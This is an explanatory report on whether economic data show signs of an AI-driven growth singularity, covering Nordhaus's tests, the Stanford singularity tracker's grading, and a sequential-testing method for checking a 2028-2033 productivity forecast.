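Growth could also rise if consumers shifted their spending towards the goods whose prices fall fastest, although this shift cannot produce unlimited growth. Nordhaus tested for it using American data on 89 categories of consumption since 1929. Spending had shifted slightly away from the goods whose prices fell fastest, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

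### Six tests and two dates

| Test | Prediction if a singularity is coming | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above 1 | Around 1, too imprecise to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
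| Capital relative to output | Rises ever faster | Slowly falling since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rising, especially intellectual property; computers' share recently fell | Positive |
| Productivity gains the statistics miss | Appear as faster productivity growth outside the IT industries | No broad rise by 2014 | Negative |

The elasticity matters most, and the data give the least information about it. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, an economics newsletter, reports that most estimates are well below 1. Nordhaus found higher values for information capital alone, though perhaps not for computing equipment since 2000. Small differences in the elasticity have large effects. For capital's share to go from 40% to 80%, the ratio of capital income to labour income must rise sixfold. That takes about 26 halvings of capital's relative cost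 by the formula above if $\sigma$ is 1.1, about ten if it is 1.25, and fewer than three if it is 2.

Productivity growth is central to the theory, but Nordhaus concedes that it is not specific evidence for it, because many other things can raise productivity. The missing-gains test checks whether a negative result could arise because the statistics understate improvements in computers. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics record, firms that use them would appear to get more output from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no general pattern of this.

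Nordhaus extended the trends for the two positive tests. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. The share was near 40% and rising by 0.47 points a year, so the remaining 40 points would take 85 years, until about 2100. He gives a margin of 20 years either way, depending on which years the trend line covers. The draft's summary table lists 100 years from the time of writing, which is within that margin. Information capital, on its own trend, would not reach 80% of all capital within a century.

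That margin is too narrow. Measured from 1990, capital's share rose by only about 0.2 points a year, which would put the crossing 200 years away. Nordhaus also warns that housing and measurement errors may account for much of the rise.

Within the model, a straight line predicts the rise in capital's share fairly well, even though growth accelerates. With Nordhaus's values for $\sigma$ and $h$, constant labour, an initial capital share of 40%, depreciation of 5% a year, and output and capital initially growing at the same rate, the share reaches 80% after about 43 years. A line based on its first year's rise gives 50 years. If the model is right, capital's share is a useful early indicator because it climbs steadily for decades before growth becomes extreme.

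Four of the six tests were negative or ambiguous, and the other two pointed to a date a century or more away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises the published version as putting 20% growth at least 100 years away. In the published article, Nordhaus says the tests can give "early warning signs".

### How early the warning would be

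The main objection is that economy-wide data would show little until a transformation had already begun. The model gives a long warning only if $\sigma$ and $h$ stay constant. If AI moved within a few years from helping people with their jobs to doing whole jobs, $\sigma$ would jump, and an estimate from data up to 2014 would be no guide to its new value. In an example from Nordhaus's draft, reducing an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last pilot makes it infinite, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the first reduction.

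A transformation that starts slowly is also hard to see in national totals. Suppose a fully automated sector produces 0.1% of output and doubles every year while the rest of the economy stands still. In the first year it adds 0.1 percentage points to growth, too little to distinguish from noise. Four years later it adds 1.6 points, about as much as the boom of 1995 to 2004, and four years after that it adds 20 points. By the arithmetic used for the Gordon–Brynjolfsson bet, a rise of 1.5 points takes one to four years to detect. The tests would therefore give perhaps only a year or two of warning. Before then, the absence of a visible rise in growth has a likelihood ratio close to one, meaning it is about as likely whether or not a transformation has begun.

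Bontadini and colleagues add reasons to expect the income shares themselves to lag. Firms have to reorganise first, as in the productivity J-curve, so the shares change later than AI's cost falls. When firms rent AI through the cloud, national accounts tend to record the cost as a running expense rather than as use of capital. A few frontier AI companies also account for most of the investment, so a change in the national figures may reflect the activity of those companies rather than their customers.

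They also suggest tracking the quality-adjusted price of AI services, which should fall before other firms change how they work. This earlier signal would be less specific, because computing prices fell for seventy years without a singularity, and a falling price raises capital's share only if $\sigma$ is above 1.

### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, launched a set of AI indicators on 10 June 2026. One part, *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), updates Nordhaus's approach every month. It follows twelve American data series for signs of a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

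The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share. It dropped the elasticity and the unmeasured productivity gains because nobody publishes timely, consistent estimates of them, though it plans to restore the test for unmeasured gains. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because the predicted direction is unclear. The ratio might rise at first if capital accumulates before automation raises output much, but it should eventually fall as each unit of capital produces more. Nordhaus's model supports this objection, since in its extreme case output per unit of capital rises without limit.

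The additions include growth in output, energy use and electricity generation, along with real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher rates. In his 2017 draft, Nordhaus predicted instead that real rates would fall to zero. The lab's prediction better fits a model in which capital becomes ever more productive, but the disagreement shows that theories can differ even on whether an indicator should rise or fall.

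Two more additions measure how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would make both the product and the machines that produce it, without paid labour. In their review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically and lower labour's share of income. Trammell is one of the tracker's researchers.

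The lab grades each series in five steps.

1. It transforms the series so that a rise points towards transformation. A share $p$ becomes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit.
2. It fits a straight line with autocorrelated noise to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997.
3. It simulates many artificial histories from this fit and refits the model to each one, to allow for error in the estimated trend.
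4. From each refitted model, it simulates values after 2019. These are centred on the trend's level in 2010, as if the trend had gone flat that year.
5. It compares the average of the latest year of real data with the same average in the simulations. A result at or below the 20th percentile is "contradictory" evidence, one from the 80th up to the 95th is "mild", and one at the 95th or above is "strong". Everything else is "neutral".

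| Grade, 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and primary energy use; capital's supply-chain share in electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
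| Contradictory | None |

Total factor productivity is output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The lab concludes from the twelve series together that there is "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

### Counting false alarms

Even if nothing has changed, each of the twelve indicators has a 20% chance of reaching the 80th percentile, so on average $12 \times 0.2 = 2.4$ of them will be graded mild or strong by chance. There is a 46% chance that at least one will be graded strong.

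| Grade | Expected number if nothing has changed | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.6 | 2 |
| Mild | 1.8 | 4 |
| Neutral | 7.2 | 6 |
| Contradictory | 2.4 | 0 |

Six indicators reached the 80th percentile, compared with an expected 2.4. If the twelve were independent, chance would produce six or more only about 2% of the time. That suggests a real signal, but the result depends on how one indicator is graded. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) counted two strong and three mild readings for May, and chance would produce five or more about 7% of the time. The change was in real interest rates, which the tracker's June version had graded neutral. Both versions included the same comment, that real interest rates were elevated but not decisively outside the historical range.

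The indicators are also far from independent. Output growth enters both productivity measures, software appears in two of the shares, and the two supply-chain measures may cover the same industry. Correlation leaves the expected number of indicators reaching the 80th percentile at 2.4 but makes extreme counts much more common. If the twelve indicators formed four independent groups of three, with the members of each group always moving together, six or more would reach the 80th percentile whenever at least two groups did. The chance of that is 18%.

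Because the rule flattens the trend in 2010, the expected number of 2.4 applies only to series that have stayed around their 2010 level. A series that was already rising before 2010 and kept rising at the same rate is now well above that level. Ignoring errors in the estimated trend, a steady yearly rise of a tenth of the noise's standard deviation adds up to 1.6 standard deviations by 2026, which is about the 95th percentile. So a slow trend can be graded strong without speeding up, and it will keep that grade for as long as it continues.

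Both strong readings are of this kind. The lab writes that capital's share "continues its historical upward trend without signs of abatement", and it says nearly the same about software and R&D. Capital's share was already rising in the 1990s, long before generative AI. If whatever caused that rise continued, it would also produce a strong reading, so the grade does little to distinguish AI from older causes. The grade is also compatible with a very distant singularity, since Nordhaus extended this trend to 2100.

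The lab chose the rule so that a persistent trend would count as evidence and a series that had been falling would have to recover before it scored. This makes sense for detecting a slow transformation, which a test for acceleration could miss. It is less suited to a claim about 2028 to 2033, because the old rate of increase would bring almost no change by then. Centring the simulations on the extended trend would show whether a series had departed from that trend, and the lab could publish both grades. Without the two strong indicators, four of the remaining ten reached the 80th percentile, which would happen by chance about 12% of the time even if the series were independent.

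One of those four is information-processing equipment, whose share of business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since returned to its level of the early 2000s. That earlier peak followed the internet boom, and no economic transformation came after it.

The procedure is strict for growth rates because a small improvement does not accumulate in them as it does in a share. If yearly productivity growth varies by 1.45 points, as in the long series used for the bet, a one-year average has to be about 1.2 points above the 2010 level to be graded mild and 2.4 points above it to be graded strong. A permanent improvement of 0.7 points would still be graded neutral in most years. Brynjolfsson's announcement of a productivity "take-off", which Fortune (2026) reported in February, and a neutral grade from the tracker could therefore both be right. Averaging growth from a fixed starting date,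 as the bet does, would eventually reveal a small but lasting gain.

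## Setting thresholds for a claim about 2028 to 2033

A series on the Stanford tracker can be graded "strong" without speeding up, so a forecaster making a claim about 2028 to 2033 has to specify which results would count against it rather than rely on the tracker's grades.

"AI will transform the economy between 2028 and 2033" sets no threshold. In 2034 a believer could cite the stock market, a sceptic could cite the unemployment rate, and nobody could tell who was right. The version below sets thresholds, so it can be proved wrong. It illustrates the method and is not a forecast, so anyone who uses it should replace the numbers with their own.

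### Seven choices

| Choice | Sample claim |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Output per hour worked in the US private nonfarm business sector |
| Data source | The Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual series, using the figures current each spring |
| Window | The six calendar years 2028 to 2033 |
| Size of change | Growth averages 3.5% a year |
| Rival claim | Growth averages 1.8% a year |
| Checkpoints | The end of 2027, the end of 2029, and each spring from 2029 |
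| Who decides | A referee whom both sides name in advance, and who picks a substitute if the bureau drops the series |

Whether a trend looks on track can depend on which quantity is measured. Using data to the end of 2025, the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) puts the probability that the American economy has entered a period of fast productivity growth at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on total factor productivity. If a claim said only "productivity", both its supporters and its critics could cite one of these figures as evidence.

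Growth of 3.5% a year would be faster than in either of the long American booms since the Second World War, 1947 to 1972 and the decade after 1996. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) puts both at 2.9% a year. It is also more than most economists expect. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists to suppose that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the economists forecast GDP growth of only 3.5% by 2050, and the sample claim needs roughly that pace two decades earlier.

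The rival claim needs a number too. Here it is the dividing line from the Gordon–Brynjolfsson bet, which is a little below recent growth.

### Adding up the evidence year by year

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) shows how to use each figure as it arrives, so the early figures can inform the assessment before the six-year average can be calculated in 2034.

1. Choose two error rates before the data arrive: $\alpha$, the chance of accepting the claim when the rival is true, and $\beta$, the chance of rejecting the claim when it is true.
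2. For each new figure, calculate the likelihood ratio between the two claims and take its logarithm.
3. Add the logarithm to a running sum that starts at zero.
4. Accept the claim if the sum reaches $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$, reject it if the sum falls to $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$, and otherwise wait for the next figure.

If yearly growth $x$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ around a mean of $\mu_1$ under the claim and $\mu_0$ under the rival, each year adds

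$$\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(x-\frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2}\right).$$

The yearly growth rates in the FRED series from 1988 to 2024 have a standard deviation of 1.24 percentage points without the pandemic years 2020 to 2022, and about 1.45 with them. Using 1.24, each year adds $1.11 \times (x - 2.65)$ to the log-likelihood ratio, where $x$ is that year's growth in percent. A year of 3.5% growth adds 0.94, and a year of 1.8% subtracts 0.94. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.10$, the bounds are $\ln 18 = 2.89$ and $\ln 0.105 = -2.25$, so a verdict takes about three typical years.

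The bounds translate into average growth rates, which are easier to compare with the news.

| Years of data | Accept the claim if growth has averaged at least | Reject it if growth has averaged at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 2.3% |

Real years are noisy, so the wait varies, averaging nearly four years if the claim is true and a little over three if the rival is true. With the larger standard deviation of 1.45, a typical year moves the sum by only 0.69, so acceptance takes five typical years.

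*Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) explains that, with exact bounds, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than Wald's. Exact bounds are hard to calculate, so the two formulas in step 4 are approximations. They assume that the sum lands exactly on a bound, but in practice it jumps past. They guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than $\alpha + \beta$. The safer bounds $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and $\ln\beta$, here 3.00 and −2.30, keep each error rate within its own limit. In this example, the approximate bounds do so too, because the jumps reduce the true error rates to roughly 2% and 5%.

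### A start in 2030

The phrase "between 2028 and 2033" could also mean that the change begins during those years. If fast growth starts in 2030, only four of the six yearly figures can show it. The table gives the chance of each result by the time the 2033 figure appears, counting from the stated year.

| | 2028 start, claim true | 2030 start, claim true | 2028 start, rival true | 2030 start, rival true |
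|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim accepted | 83% | 67% | 2% | 2% |
| Claim rejected | 4% | 4% | 89% | 76% |
| No verdict | 12% | 29% | 9% | 22% |

A later start mainly makes an undecided result more likely, so the two sides should agree beforehand how to interpret one. Counting it as "not shown" seems fair, since the claimant chose the window.

Starting the count in 2028 when the change starts in 2030 is a worse mistake. Two ordinary years at 1.8% would take the sum to −1.88, and it would then need about five years of fast growth to reach 2.89, which is too late for the window. The sum would also have a 45% chance of hitting the lower bound by the 2029 figure, which would mean rejecting a true claim before the change had begun.

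A forecaster who cannot name the starting year can use a variant from factory quality control, the cumulative sum chart, which resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative, so slow years before the change don't count against the claim. With the same upper bound, this chart detects the change a little under four years after it begins and raises a false alarm about once in ninety years. It has no lower bound, so the forecaster can't use it to reject the claim without adding a final date.

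### An ordinary boom would pass

Wald's test shows which of two claims fits the data better, even if both are wrong. The results below are for the internet boom, counting from 1998.

| Year | Growth | Added | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3.4% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1999 | 3.9% | 1.40 | 2.18 |
| 2000 | 3.0% | 0.36 | 2.54 |
| 2001 | 2.8% | 0.16 | 2.70 |
| 2002 | 4.4% | 1.91 | 4.60 |

The test would have accepted the 3.5% claim in 2002, although the trend was about 2.9% and the boom was over by about 2005. Any growth rate above 2.65%, halfway between the two claims, pushes the sum upwards in the long run.

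The remedy is to test the claim against a second rival, a boom with 2.9% growth, but this rival is hard to distinguish from the claim using productivity figures. A typical year would add only 0.12 toward acceptance, so accepting the claim would take about 25 years. A forecaster who expects something bigger than the internet boom has to claim a higher growth rate. If the claim were 5%, two typical years would be almost enough to accept it over the 2.9% rival.

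For twenty years, economists at the regional Federal Reserve banks have studied the more modest question of whether productivity growth has moved from a slow period to a fast one. The Cleveland Fed uses a model with two growth rates, 1.3% and 3.0%, and estimates the probability that the economy is in the fast state. Using only the data available at the time, the model would have detected the changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years. It detects changes faster than a model using productivity alone because it also includes wages and consumer spending, which follow the same trend over the long run. It has also given several false signals, mostly around recessions.

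The San Francisco Fed ran its own model on data ending in 1997, when the boom was already under way. Both productivity measures suggested fast growth, labour productivity more strongly, but neither was conclusive. The bank finds today's mixed readings similar and is cautiously optimistic as a result. The false signals are a reason to remain cautious.

### Capability, adoption, output

Productivity figures for the window will not begin to arrive until 2029, and they cannot show that AI caused any growth. Both problems are reasons to watch the two steps that must come before AI can raise output per hour: AI systems have to become able to do the work, and firms have to use them.

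The checkpoint values below are illustrative. The third row bridges a gap between using AI and gaining from it.

| Link | Latest figure | End of 2027: claim / rival | End of 2029: claim / rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: five-day freelance software jobs that AI does as cheaply and reliably as a person | None published | 40% / 20% | 90% / 60% |
| Adoption: firms using AI in any business function (Census Bureau) | 24.6% (autumn 2026) | 45% / 35% | 70% / 50% |
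| Effect: executives who report that AI has changed productivity or employment at their firm | About 10% (early 2026) | 30% / 15% | 60% / 25% |
| Output: yearly productivity growth | 2.2% (2025) | No difference | 3.5% / 1.8% (average of 2028 and 2029) |

The capability measure comes from the scenarios that Karger and colleagues gave their forecasters. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all five-day freelance software jobs by 2030, and a capability counts only if AI matches people on cost and reliability. The rival's values are also high, because someone who doubts the economic effect may still fully expect AI to improve. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. A capability result alone will therefore leave most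 of the disagreement unresolved.

A threshold for adoption has to specify its exact source. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 about 18% of American firms used AI by the Census Bureau's count, while 41% of workers in another survey said they used generative AI at work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI. Even within the Census survey, weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). A 30% threshold would therefore already have been met using the weighted figure, but would still have been 12 points away using the unweighted one.

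The rival's adoption values continue the present trend. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows use by all firms rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early autumn 2026. A straight line through those two points reaches 35% at the end of 2027 and 52% at the end of 2029, while an S-curve reaches 38% and 63%. So a reading near 60% in 2029 would be weak evidence for either side.

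Firms' plans give an early indication of adoption. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June adoption had matched that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put planned use at 20% to 23% in the first months of 2026, slightly below the adoption that followed. If only 35% of firms plan to use AI when the bureau asks in mid-2027, the claim's figure of 45% will already look doubtful.

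AI adoption can rise a long way with little effect on employment or productivity. Nine in ten of the executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect on either over the previous three years. The surveyed executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5 points a year. The sample claim needs 1.7 points a year more than its rival, over three times the gain the executives expected. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compares two rounds of a Census question about jobs. In early 2024, 94.6% of firms said that AI had not changed their total employment. Two years later, with far more firms using AI, the share was 95.7%.

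Because the claim needs every link, a missed checkpoint counts for more than a met one. Suppose someone initially gives the claim a 20% probability, and that AI has a 90% chance of reaching the 2027 capability checkpoint if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. Meeting the checkpoint raises the claim's probability to 27%, while missing it cuts the probability to 6%. Suppose also that, if AI meets the first checkpoint, adoption has an 80% chance of meeting its own if the claim is true and 35% if it is false. Meeting both checkpoints raises the probability to 46%, while meeting only the first lowers it to 10%. So by early 2028, a year before the first productivity figure for the window, the claim could have close to even odds or be very unlikely.

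### Refuted, late or unsupported

In the spring of 2030, with two years of productivity figures, the results could fall into four groups.

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Growth in 2028 and 2029 averages 1.6% or less | The test rejects the claim |
| Growth averages between 1.6% and 2.65%, with the first three links near the claim's values | The change may be late |
| Capability is near the claim's value, with adoption and effects near the rival's | The claim lacks support, and better AI models alone will not supply it |
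| Growth averages 4% or more, with adoption and effects near the rival's | Productivity has boomed, but probably not because of AI |

The "late" result needs rules most. If growth averages 1.8% in 2028 and 2029, it must average 4.35% over the other four years for the whole window to reach 3.5%. A claimant who still believes in the change should make a new claim, with 2030 as its first year, before the 2030 figure comes out. The old sum stays on the record, and the new one starts at zero. The claimant can attribute the delay to firms that are still reorganising, as in the productivity J-curve, but only if the third link supports it. Reports from executives in 2029 that they see no effect would be poor evidence that a large one is coming.

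A result that fails to support the claim is much weaker evidence against it than a result that refutes it. Neither a capability score halfway between the two values nor one strong quarter of productivity growth changes the probability much. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, a New York Fed article from November 2006, note that annualised quarterly productivity growth had been above 5% or below zero 43% of the time since 1947. The 4.9% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for the third quarter of 2026 is therefore not unusual.

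### How thresholds fail

Running an ordinary significance test at the 5% level once a year for six years gives about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm. Running it quarterly raises the chance to about 25%. Wald's bounds allow for repeated looks, but only if people stop at the first crossing. *Safe Testing* (2019) points out that if they keep looking, the chance that the sum reaches the upper bound at some point can exceed $\alpha$. The safer bound of 3.00 removes this problem, however often and however long people look. It is only slightly higher than Wald's upper bound and is the better choice for a claim that people will discuss every month.

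The same approach works for comparing two forecasters. When their forecasts reach several periods ahead, some are always unresolved. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) presents a method that names a winner only once the unresolved forecasts can no longer change the result.

People can also choose the threshold or the starting year after seeing the data. Under the rule above, a test starting in 2011 would have rejected the 3.5% claim on its first figure, because productivity fell that year. A test starting in 2020 would have accepted it on its first figure, because the pandemic jump of 5.5% adds 3.19 to the sum. Publishing a dated copy of the claim prevents people from changing the starting year later, but it doesn't protect against an unusual year inside the window. The standard deviation of 1.24 excludes the very years that would have caused these errors.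 With a standard deviation of 1.45, the 2020 jump adds only 2.33, and the sum from 2020 to 2025 never reaches either bound. Capping the amount any single year can add or subtract at 1.5 would also work, since every verdict would then need at least two years. Both changes would delay a correct verdict somewhat.

When people have a reason to raise an indicator, it may rise even if the thing it measures does not, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. The Census survey counts a firm as an AI user if it used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, so one employee asking a chatbot one question would be enough. If a government based subsidies on that figure, it would soon rise, even if firms made little real use of AI. The third link offers some protection, because a firm that adopts AI for show has less reason to report a gain from it, and a widening gap between the two rows would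 be a warning. For capability, the referee can draw a new sample of freelance jobs at each checkpoint, after the AI companies have released their models, and let the clients judge the work. This costs more than rerunning an old benchmark and makes results from different years harder to compare.

Statistical agencies revise their data, sometimes by enough to change a verdict. In 2024 a revision raised American productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year. The Cleveland Fed's model had indicated slow trend growth before the revision, but with the revised data and one more quarter, it put the chance of fast growth at 41%. In the sample test, the same revision to four years of data would move the sum by 0.93, as much as a typical year does. A simple precaution is to recalculate the sum each spring and make a verdict final only if it still holds after the following year's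 revision.

That precaution delays the judgment by a year and can still lead to the wrong conclusion. For about a year from mid-2005, the model that Kahn and Rich used showed signs of a slowdown. Revised wage data then removed those signs, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich concluded that the trend was still strong. Economists now date the slowdown to 2005, so the early signs were right, and anyone who waited for the revised data would have dismissed them.

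A change in the survey can cause the same problem. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods and services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. Measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18%, so a forecast of 15% by the end of the year would have come true because of the new wording. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) includes a chart with a gap between the two series and a label marking them as not comparable. If an agency asks both questions for a few months, the referee can convert one series to the other. If it doesn't, the referee should restart the adoption row with new values for both sides.

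The claim should also allow for saturation. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. Once nearly all of them do, a yes-or-no question can't track further growth in their use, and hours of use per worker would be a better measure. The claim should specify that second measure, and the adoption level at which to switch to it, before the first is saturated.

Many AI forecasts also assume that governments do not intervene. The sample claim could include the condition that no American law halts the training of new frontier models for more than six months. If such a law passes, the claim is void rather than true or late. Because this could spare a forecaster whose claim was already failing, the claimant should also give a probability for the claim without the condition, which the referee can score whether or not such a law passes.

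### The price of a false alarm

The error rates of 5% and 10% are conventions. Someone who has to act on the claim should instead set the threshold by what each mistake costs. Let $C_F$ be the cost of acting when the rival is true, and $C_L$ the cost of failing to act in time when the claim is true. Acting pays once the odds in favour of the claim exceed $C_F/C_L$, so the running sum has to reach

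$$\ln\frac{C_F}{C_L} - \ln(\text{starting odds}).$$

Starting from 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, a sum of 2.89 raises the probability to 82%. Waiting for that sum makes sense if a false alarm is about four and a half times as bad as a late one. If a late alarm is twice as bad as a false one, the sum needs to reach only 0.69, and a single typical year is enough. The formula leaves out the option of waiting for one more figure, which is useful if the action is hard to reverse.

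Detecting a change in trend late can lead to bad policy. Policymakers took years to recognise that productivity growth had slowed in about 1973. They overestimated how fast the economy could grow and set interest rates too low. Kahn and Rich write that many economists believe this contributed to the double-digit inflation that followed. In the 1990s, Federal Reserve officials did recognise the effect of new technology, and held off raising rates even though the economy was strong.

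One claim can have two thresholds, a low one for cheap and reversible steps and a high one for the verdict. A labour ministry could start designing retraining schemes when the sum passes 0.7, while the finance ministry waits until the sum passes 2.9 to change its revenue forecasts.
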